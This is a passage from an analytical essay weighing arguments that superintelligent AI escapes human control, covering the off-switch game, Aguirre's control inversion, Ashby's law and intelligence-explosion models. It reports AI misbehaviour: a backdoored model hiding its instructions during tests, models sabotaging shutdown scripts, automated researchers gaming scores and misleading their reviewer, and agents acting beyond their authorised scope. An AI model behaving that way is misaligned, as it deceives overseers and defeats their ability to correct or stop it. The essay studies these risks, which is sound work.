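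The comparison with evolution has weaknesses. Unlike natural selection, developers choose the training data, look at the results and retrain a model that misbehaves. MIRI grants that deep learning finds working solutions much less randomly than natural selection does. It also seems reasonable to expect training to produce a goal close to the trained task, rather than one drawn at random from all possible goals.

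In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, high intelligence alone would not guarantee that a machine is good. But the thesis does not establish how likely training is to produce a bad goal, and the evolutionary story provides only one example of that happening.

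MIRI replies that tests could not show whether a very capable system had good goals or was only pretending to. If a candidate for high office plays a board game fairly while knowing that others are watching, that doesn't show how they would use real power. Similarly, a superintelligence with bad goals would have an obvious reason to behave well until it could take over. Developers could find out what it would do only by giving it that opportunity, and they might not survive if its goals were bad.

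This is a serious point, but if good behaviour in tests is no evidence of good goals, hardly any observation could count against the second premise, and readers have to accept it largely on theory. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) chose the Yudkowsky and Soares argument as a case of very high uncertainty on which to test their method. They observe that direct measurements of a system may be available when uncertainty is low, but that when it is very high, people may have only structural and theoretical arguments, which themselves need grounding in fact.

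### Instrumental goals and the wish to dominate

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the third premise in *Instrumental Convergence*, another of the book's supplements, by comparing it to drivers who are heading for many different places but almost all have to stop for fuel. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the point in 2008. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) explains that artificial agents have no evolutionary history that would give them a lust for power, but they could meet nearly all goals better with more resources.

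Survival is also useful for almost any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell as saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hinton expects that a system able to break a task into subgoals of its own choosing will find that gaining more control helps with almost anything.

MIRI adds that a capable system would resist changes to its goals, because it would achieve less of what it currently aims for if people gave it a different aim. This resistance would undermine retraining, which is how developers usually fix a faulty model. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to prevent people from building a rival, and to prefer a plan that takes a week over one that takes a century, because the faster plan leaves less time for things to go wrong.

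LeCun disagrees with this picture, and has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He thinks people have that wish because they descend from social animals that competed for rank, and that developers need not build it into a machine. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to have something like animal instincts. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection of their own and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* examines his argument.

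Omohundro's argument does not depend on such instincts. Russell's coffee robot, which neither fears death nor cares about rank, avoids the off switch only because it cannot deliver coffee once it is switched off. LeCun has also answered that engineers would write safeguards into a robot's objective. This is plausible for a coffee robot, but for a superhuman system it assumes that engineers can reliably instil whatever they choose, which contradicts the second premise.

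LeCun's objection is stronger if it focuses on how open-ended the system's goal is. A system that translates a letter and then stops would gain almost nothing from acquiring a data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system would keep seeking resources because it has preferences that "aren't fundamentally satiable", but many useful tasks don't involve such preferences. However, they expect a superintelligence to end up with many strange goals, and a single open-ended one might be enough to make it keep seeking resources.

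Bengio traces the danger to agency, the capacity to plan and act in the world in pursuit of goals. A system that only explains and predicts has no reason to stay switched on, and he has proposed an alternative design on that basis. MIRI agrees that goal-directed behaviour is the source of the danger but doubts that developers can leave it out. To finish a long project, a system has to anticipate obstacles and keep going when it meets them, and MIRI regards this as essentially the same as pursuing a goal. It cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did more long-term planning than its predecessors and was also more persistent. Companies are deliberately building this persistence because customers will pay for it. So even if Bengio is right that capable AI does not need agency, the third premise may still hold for the systems that companies sell.

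### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a group at Berkeley that included Russell, modeled the dispute over shutdown as a small mathematical game. A robot is considering an action with some value *U* to a human. The robot's only aim is to produce value for the human, but it is unsure what *U* is. The human can tell whether the action is good or bad. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or press the off switch.

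Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off gives 0.
- Deferring gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and presses the switch if it is bad.

"The Off-Switch Game" defines a robot's incentive to defer to a human, Δ, as the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative. If deferring is worth 6, acting without asking is worth −2, and switching itself off is worth 0, then Δ = 6 − max(−2, 0) = 6. Because Δ is positive, a robot that wants what is best for the human will leave its off switch alone.

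The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision carries information. If the switch worked at random, waiting would only give a mixture of acting and switching off, which can never beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the gain Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

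The table below shows how the result changes as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, while the two possible values stay the same. The last column replaces the perfect human with one who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
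| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

At 90% confidence, deferring to the perfect human beats acting by 2, but at 99% it does so by only 0.2. At 100%, the robot has no incentive to defer, because the human's decision can no longer give it any information. A robot that is 99% confident does better to bypass a human who errs even one time in twenty. In general, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational.

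A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. The Berkeley group gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly certain would treat competent adults the same way.

They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

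Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better, a rough gauge of the human's judgement. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of deferring, which grows with the robot's uncertainty, σ², and the quality of the human's judgement. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. As σ² approaches zero, so does the first term, and it can no longer outweigh the second.

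Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine loses too much usefulness if designers make it very unsure of what people want. A robot with only a vague idea of the human's preferences cannot pick out useful actions, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose system would. A company that competes on usefulness therefore has some reason to prefer a machine that is confident about what people want.

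The original game has a single round, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the human's preferences. If the robot could learn them another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Later work has found more situations in which a robot may not defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the players private information. An AI may then avoid shutdown even though the human is rational and the two share the same payoffs, because the human may reasonably but mistakenly press the switch without having seen what makes an action worthwhile. Some obvious remedies can make the problem worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reformulates the game and again notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

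The game weakens the third premise somewhat, because it describes a goal that gives a machine a reason to keep its off switch. But the robot in the game already aims to benefit the human, so someone must already have solved much of the problem described in the second premise. Developers also don't train today's language models by giving them explicit probabilities about human preferences. The game is therefore more useful as a specification for a safer machine than as reassurance about the machines companies are building.

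### Whether the more capable side wins

Tegmark often argues that intelligence is a source of power by pointing out that people control tigers because people are smarter, not stronger. This comparison is the core of the fourth premise. Russell uses chess instead. In a passage quoted by MIRI, he notes that a laptop program can now beat any human player, and asks his audience to imagine the world as a larger chess board. MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although experiments would slow them down.

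The chess comparison also leaves out people's initial advantage. Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas people start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. A grandmaster would beat Stockfish if Stockfish began without its queen and rooks. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would make itself indispensable, or stay undetected, until it could win. Developers are also giving AI systems wide access to the world, since a system buried underground without a network connection would be safe but useless. MIRI's answer is persuasive only if the system can hide its aims for as long as it is weak, so the fourth premise depends on MIRI's earlier claim that tests would not expose it.

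Others doubt that there would be a conflict, because under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law does not apply when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it, just as people did not keep "trading" with horses once they had cars.

A misaligned AI might cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, much as people keep bees to pollinate crops, mostly avoid jellyfish and pay no attention to plankton. But these relationships last only while the weaker party provides something hard to replace, or while the stronger party has no use for its habitat. Many rainforest species died out even though nobody had anything against them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only this sort of indifference and a superintelligence whose projects are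 large enough to need the resources people live on. The size of those projects again depends on whether its goals are open-ended.

Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Readers tend to neglect the third, but weaker systems will probably fail first, and people might learn from those failures or become frightened enough to stop. MIRI expects early failures to help little, because many of the important problems would appear only once a system is dangerous, and developers would have to solve them on the first critical try.

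The conclusion that people lose control is therefore well supported only for a superhuman system that pursues open-ended goals, has the wrong goals and can hide this from its developers. This claim is narrower than "if anyone builds it", though companies could easily build such a system without intending to. Refuting the argument would not make AGI safe either, since Aguirre holds that many of the risks would remain even if somebody solved alignment.

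### Experiments on misaligned goals

Anthropic's January 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents" described a model that researchers had trained to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and, according to MIRI, reasoned rather incompetently about when to lie so that its developers would release it. This shows that a model can behave well in tests while set to do something else afterwards. It is not evidence that ordinary training produces such models, because the researchers trained this one to do so deliberately.

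Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested the third premise more directly in 2025. It gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script, even in some runs where they had been told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped doing this when told clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

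Given the DeepMind result, a general urge to survive is an unlikely explanation. But training had made the models persistent at finishing tasks, and they interfered with the switch as a by-product, much as Russell's coffee robot example would suggest. This modestly supports the premise, although a clearer instruction was enough to remove the problem in that setting.

The best recent evidence against the second premise is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods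 and trying each one on a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip.

The experimenters took steps to rule out superficial fixes. They tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured what share of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on each. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark score. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

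On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained baseline on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and held up in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates longer adversarial conversations. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

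A smaller experiment is closer to what worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because a model was used to correct a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and with around 2,400 examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

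These results count against the claim that developers cannot shape what their models do. Developers can evidently reduce a failure that they know about and can measure, and can do so with few resources. It is harder to tell whether this also changes the system's goals, since the experiment measured only behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an automated researcher has nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

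The experimenters also flagged 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score through random variation. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals, and one agent planned to defend a banned technique "as a generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 became a reported result. The rate was low and the agents were not trying hard to escape detection, but some of them pursued the score instead of their assigned task of making models safer.

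In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope in the real world, and Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also found that the biased reasoning it had identified became less common across successive production models, which it thinks is probably due to better training environments. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, but says it is still difficult to reliably identify the most worrying ones before release.

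## Loss of control because people cannot keep up

Aguirre thinks that people would lose control of a superintelligence even if developers learned to give it exactly the goals they intended, because it would act too fast, and in ways too complicated, for anyone to direct it.

He sketched this argument in *Keep the Future Human* and developed it in *Control Inversion*, an essay that the Future of Life Institute published on 13 November 2025. *Control Inversion* argues only that, on the current path, people would not control what they are building, and it does not recommend policies.

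### What counts as control

Aguirre sets five conditions for "meaningful human control" of an AI system:

- Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it will not cross.
- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

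Comprehensibility matters most here because the other conditions are of little use without it. Someone with a working override may never learn which decision to reverse. Wiener made the same point about the off switch in 1960.

Control in this sense is different from alignment. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives the example of ChatGPT refusing to help a user mix a poison. Most people will approve, but the system has still not done what the user told it to do. He expects a far more capable system either to obey some human chain of command absolutely or to sometimes disobey people based on its own view of what is good for them. In the second case, it might be aligned but would not be under control. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it looks, though, because OpenAI trained the model to refuse and could train it to stop,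 so the company can still modify the system's goals even if the user can't.

The five conditions are also a high standard. Voters understand little of what their government does from day to day, cannot reverse its individual decisions and have no emergency switch, yet most people would say that a working democracy gives them some control. A stricter definition makes it easier to show that control fails. Aguirre defends the high standard by arguing that governments have made enormous efforts to control their most powerful weapons, and that superintelligence would be even more dangerous. That seems a fair reason to require more control than voters have.

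He then offers three lines of argument that people could not meet this standard:

1. Control is adversarial. It sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would lose whatever constraints they began with.
2. Even if alignment were perfect, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control "either impossible or meaningless".
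3. Companies are developing AI in a race, under economic pressure to delegate, and the systems may spread on their own. All of this undermines control measures.

The adversarial argument assumes a conflict, so it depends largely on whether the system has the wrong goals. The argument about racing describes present conditions, which governments might change. Only the argument about speed and complexity would apply to a loyal system built by careful people.

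### The slow chief executive

Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a large company. No chief executive can follow everything that happens, but Aguirre accepts that one with the right staff can understand the big picture and make meaningful decisions. He then supposes that everyone else in the company works at 100 times the executive's speed.

One working day for her is now 100 working days for the staff, or nearly five months. If she takes five minutes to answer a question, the person who asked it waits more than eight hours. If she takes a week off, the staff do about two years of work. If twenty matters a day used to reach her, she could give each one 24 minutes. Now 2,000 arrive, so she can either consider twenty properly and ignore the other 99%, or give each one about 14 seconds.

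*Control Inversion* uses a milder version, in which the executive runs at one fiftieth of the company's speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells it in issue 435 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). In his account, the staff mean well, but they find ways to work around an executive who is slow and often unavailable, and they gradually move her authority to people who can act in real time. Clark, whose company builds these systems, calls the analogy "quite persuasive", but he takes it as a guide to problems that people will have to solve and does not conclude that they are insoluble.

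*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control in general as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail if the indicators lag behind events or the interventions come at the wrong time. Both failures happen to the slow executive. While she spends an hour on a report, the staff do more than twelve days' work, so the report is out of date before she finishes it. Her instructions then reach people who have moved on to something else.

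The staff in this example are ordinary people who work quickly, so the same problem could arise with AGI no cleverer than its operators. Aguirre grants elsewhere in the chapter that there is a case that AI at a human or expert level "could be manageable", since the world already manages many clever people. His example gives some reason to doubt this if the AI works much faster than people do.

But the executive could make the company wait by reserving twenty decisions a day, such as whether to close a plant or buy a rival, and forbidding the staff to go ahead without her. This would waste most of their speed, and a competitor that did not wait would overtake the company. The example therefore shows that keeping control would put a company at a disadvantage and that companies would be tempted to give it up, but not that control would be impossible for people willing to accept the disadvantage.

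A contribution to the newsletter Understanding AI defends a similar division of labour. AI would make tactical decisions, much as Waymo's self-driving cars already decide how to drive from second to second, while generals would still choose where on the battlefield to fly and what kinds of target to attack. A reader objected that this seems to assume a level of intelligence that AI cannot exceed. AI may well become better than generals at strategy, but skill is not the only reason to give someone the final say. A homeowner decides what to build even though the architect knows more about building. A more serious problem is that strategic questions would also come up 100 times as often.

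The general idea is older than Aguirre's essay. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that people would find it increasingly hard to control what happens once machines did nearly all productive work, including management. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra's 2023 analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no real adult allies. Cotra used it to illustrate how hard it is to train systems much smarter than their trainers. The child mainly struggles to know which adults to trust, whereas Aguirre's executive falls behind even though everyone can be trusted.

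### The fern and General Motors

Aguirre's other example involves a gap in understanding as well as speed. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws included "do what the fern wants", he argues, the fern and the company would differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" would not apply.

In an interactive version of the essay, Aguirre tells the story from the AGI's side. The reader is a newly created AGI, loyally committed to carrying out the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some detailed notes, and the AGI can ask it one question a week. Even a loyal AGI will have to make many judgement calls on its own, and Aguirre asks whether the fern is truly in control.

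The comparison with a fern assumes too much because it leaves out abilities that people have. A person can ask for clean drinking water and complain if it tastes of petrol, but a real fern cannot state a goal or notice that somebody has failed to meet it. The example therefore cannot show how much control a slow and limited being with these abilities could exercise. The interactive version restores some of them by giving the fern notes and a weekly question, which makes its situation look less hopeless.

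### Ashby's law

Aguirre believes that these differences can be "put on a formal level" through the law of requisite variety. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it around. Ashby used "variety" for the number of distinct possibilities. In words, a regulator with few different responses cannot cancel out many different disturbances, so some of their variety will reach the outcome. As an inequality:

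V(O) ≥ V(D) / V(R)

V(D) is the number of distinct disturbances, V(R) is the number of responses available to the regulator, and V(O) is the number of kinds of outcome that remain. The inequality assumes that if the regulator always gave the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. A small case has six disturbances and two responses:

| Disturbance | Outcome after response X | Outcome after response Y |
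|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D |
| 2 | B | E |
| 3 | C | F |
| 4 | D | A |
| 5 | E | B |
| 6 | F | C |

A regulator that answers disturbances 1 to 3 with X and 4 to 6 with Y limits the outcomes to A, B and C. No strategy can produce fewer than three outcomes, because with two responses for six disturbances, the regulator has to use one response for at least three of them, and each use leads to a different outcome.

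The same reasoning works for larger numbers. If a regulator faces 1,000 distinct disturbances and has 10 responses, it must use some response for at least 100 of them, so it cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than 100 kinds. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction: log V(O) ≥ log V(D) − log V(R), where the right side is 3 − 1 = 2 in base 10. The regulator would need 1,000 responses to reduce the outcomes to one kind.

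### What the law leaves open

Aguirre says that Ashby's law "roughly" requires a control system to have as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. This is too strong, because the law counts only disturbances that would affect the outcomes being regulated. A living room contains around 10²⁷ independently moving air molecules, yet a thermostat can keep it comfortable just by turning a heater on or off. Vast numbers of different molecular arrangements have the same temperature, and the thermostat only has to regulate temperature.

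Alongside the law, Aguirre mentions the "good regulator theorem", which holds roughly that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The same qualification applies, because the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the outcome.

So a person in charge of a superintelligence might need to hold only a few things steady. People already govern much that they do not understand in detail. A health minister who cannot perform surgery can still see whether more of a hospital's patients are dying, and replace its managers if so. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could remain in control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling the AI. They could also keep control at a higher level while losing it at a lower one.

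These examples are only partly reassuring. A thermostat works because its designer knew which variable mattered and could measure it. People care about many things that nobody can measure like this, including freedom and the truth of what they read, and a superintelligence might affect them in ways that nobody thought to watch. The health minister also relies on doctors, auditors and journalists who think about as fast as the managers they check. No human could check a superintelligence in the same way. People don't always govern well even at human speed, and Aguirre's own list of things that they can no longer turn off includes oil companies, social media and capitalism.

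The last chapter of Ashby's book, "Amplifying Regulation", explains that a regulator cannot exceed its own capacity directly, but can build or select another regulator that has more. A householder can spend an hour installing a thermostat that then makes thousands of switching decisions. Someone still has to pick out a suitable machine from all the unsuitable ones, so the work moves from supervision to design. Wiener thought it belonged there when people cannot interfere in time.

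This is a problem for Aguirre's argument. Ashby's law shows that his executive cannot regulate her company alone, because she has too few responses. But her staff have plenty, and if they are loyal they will use them on her behalf, so the law doesn't show that she will fail to get what she wants.

### Chains of delegation

Aguirre argues against the AI companies' plan to build up control in stages by having each generation of AI align the next. He imagines that the fern charms a first grader with its fronds, and the child agrees to look after it. The first grader writes instructions for a second grader, with a note persuading them to follow along. The second grader does the same for a third grader, and so on up to a college graduate, a manager, an executive and finally the head of General Motors. Each step might feel as if it were working. But he argues that the notes will make almost no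 difference, and that the company will do what the fern wants almost exactly to the extent that its chief executive, board and shareholders happen to care about children and ferns.

Small errors would make things worse. If the children go all the way to twelfth grade, the chain has sixteen links. If each link passed on the fern's wishes faithfully 95% of the time and nobody corrected mistakes, the wishes would get through the whole chain intact only 44% of the time. At 99% reliability per link, that would rise to 85%. Real chains can do better, because people can compare the results with the original request and go back to fix mistakes.

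The reply is a good argument against a company that cannot tell whether its latest system cares about people. It doesn't help the separate claim that control fails even if the system means well, because it makes the outcome depend on what the most powerful member of the chain cares about. If the head of General Motors really wanted to serve the fern, the chain would succeed.

### How AI might absorb power

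A tool gives power to whoever holds it, but Aguirre expects AI to give less and absorb more as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He concludes that the first developer of superintelligence would not control it for long, "if at all", and would merely be the one who brought an uncontrollable power into the world. *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), a Future of Life Institute newsletter, presents Aguirre's "findings" as correcting the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power and wealth. "Findings" is too strong a word, because his conclusion rests mostly on argument.

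"Power" here can mean getting what you want or being the one who decides. A loyal superintelligence would greatly increase people's power to get what they want, but it would take over most of the deciding. Chin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bales that similarly distinguishes incapacitation, in which AI undermines people's power to acquire desirable things, from disenfranchisement, in which AI plays the key role in determining humanity's future. Aguirre's well-meaning superintelligence would disenfranchise people without incapacitating them. He says a world run by powerful uncontrolled AI "wouldn't be our world", though he accepts that it might be a good one to live in.

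People who accepted that bargain, as some happily might, could no longer check whether the system was still loyal, or correct it if it had misunderstood them. This is the strongest reason to refuse it. Because what people want changes, Chin and colleagues similarly include the ability to reset goals in their idea of control. Someone who approves every proposal because the advice has always been good may also stop forming goals of their own. Aguirre asks at what point the human's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

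### How much of this is mathematics

Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". He argues that nobody can meaningfully control something they can't understand or predict, and that anyone who could understand and predict a superintelligence would be superintelligent themselves. He compares this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to Turing's proof that no single procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop.

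The second half of that reasoning is doubtful. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes some work, but anyone can confirm it in a minute. A person can also be confident that Stockfish will beat them without predicting a single move. Neither point helps with a plan whose effects appear only decades later, so how serious the difficulty is depends on the decision. Turing's result rules out a general method for telling whether a program will stop, but mathematicians can still prove that many particular programs do.

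Ashby's inequality is a mathematical result, so anyone who accepts its assumptions must accept the bound of 100 outcomes. But nobody has counted the disturbances a superintelligence would cause to the things people value, or the responses available to people, so there are no numbers to put into it. The step from the inequality to "people cannot control superintelligence" is an analogy, like the executive and the fern. Yampolskiy (2020) was more cautious in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that nobody had formally established that people could control AGI or superintelligence. It might be reasonable to require that proof from anyone who wants to build either, but the lack of a proof does not show that control is impossible.

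Aguirre says "approaches" for two reasons. The formal results are less thorough and less well vetted than those in pure mathematics, and he hopes that a general intelligence built very carefully, by methods unlike today's, could have provable safety properties. *Control Inversion* likewise allows that developers might in theory reach controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, whose properties are mathematically proven, if they expanded the systems' capability gradually and with extreme care. Aguirre thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices.

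## AI that does AI research, and why the calls grew urgent in 2026

If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the gap between them and the people in charge could widen every month, unlike in Aguirre's analogy of the slow chief executive, whose staff work at a constant speed. I. J. Good explained in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so his ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are, and so would each of its successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

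"Unquestionably" is too strong. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new designer, though cleverer than the last, faces harder problems. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get better, progress slows, even with no people involved.

Good's argument makes timing important to the calls for restraint. When progress is steady, a government that sees something alarming has time to investigate and pass a law. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a law that took a year to pass would arrive after ten years' worth of progress at today's rate. Safety researchers would still be studying one model when companies were already using its successors. A halt at that point would require legal powers and monitoring that were already in place, which is why *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools before asking for a slowdown.

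### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study innovation describe the contest between better researchers and harder problems with two numbers. One of them, λ, measures how much faster improvements come when research effort grows. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice as many improvements in the same time, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The other number, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI:

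dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and E is research effort. Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the formula and dividing by A gives the growth rate, where c is a constant:

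growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Every doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up. With β = 1.2, each takes about 1.15 times as long, so progress slows down. Every case in the table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this figure, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Ten doublings raise A about a thousandfold.

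| Case | λ − β | First doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.5 months | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 26 months |
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| λ = 1, β = 1.2 | −0.2 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months | 91 months |
| Chan and colleagues' central figures, λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 0.39 | 4.5 months | 1.2 months | 0.3 months | 18 months |

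A modest change in β determines whether a thousandfold gain takes about two years or more than seven. The formula also implies, absurdly, that with β = 0.8 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 35 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues mean only that years of advances take months or less. They accept that the model breaks down in the limit, because hardware can run only so fast and researchers must solve some problems in sequence.

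The philosopher Toby Ord studied this limit more closely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He showed that growth can head towards infinity only if the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly approaches zero. He also pointed to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which would still be fast enough to concern legislators.

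### What bottlenecks do to the result

The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. An automated researcher still has to train an AI system to test an idea for a better training method, and better software does not create more chips. If the supply of chips is fixed and four times as many automated researchers get only twice as much done, λ halves. In the case with β = 0.8, λ − β then falls from 0.2 to −0.3, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Even with Chan and colleagues' more explosive figures, λ − β would fall from 0.39 to −0.31.

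Nobody knows whether the real penalty is that large. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already learn something about large models by extrapolating from very small ones, and they may get better at it.

Some research also takes a long time no matter how many researchers work on it. The main training run for a leading model can last three months or more, although developers can keep improving the model afterward. Data may run short too, especially in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from slow, expensive work in the physical world.

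AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to build a model, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and it will hardly improve again until AI also helps with the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

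These bottlenecks make an endless explosion implausible, but a spurt of progress that stalled after a year could still produce systems that nobody was yet ready to control.

### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues' paper, which warns about automated AI research, came out on 28 September 2026. It has 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and several economists and policy researchers. Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Some signatories therefore hold senior positions at companies that are trying to automate AI research.

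They claim that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They estimate that OpenAI alone could run between 2 million and 200 million automated researchers, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

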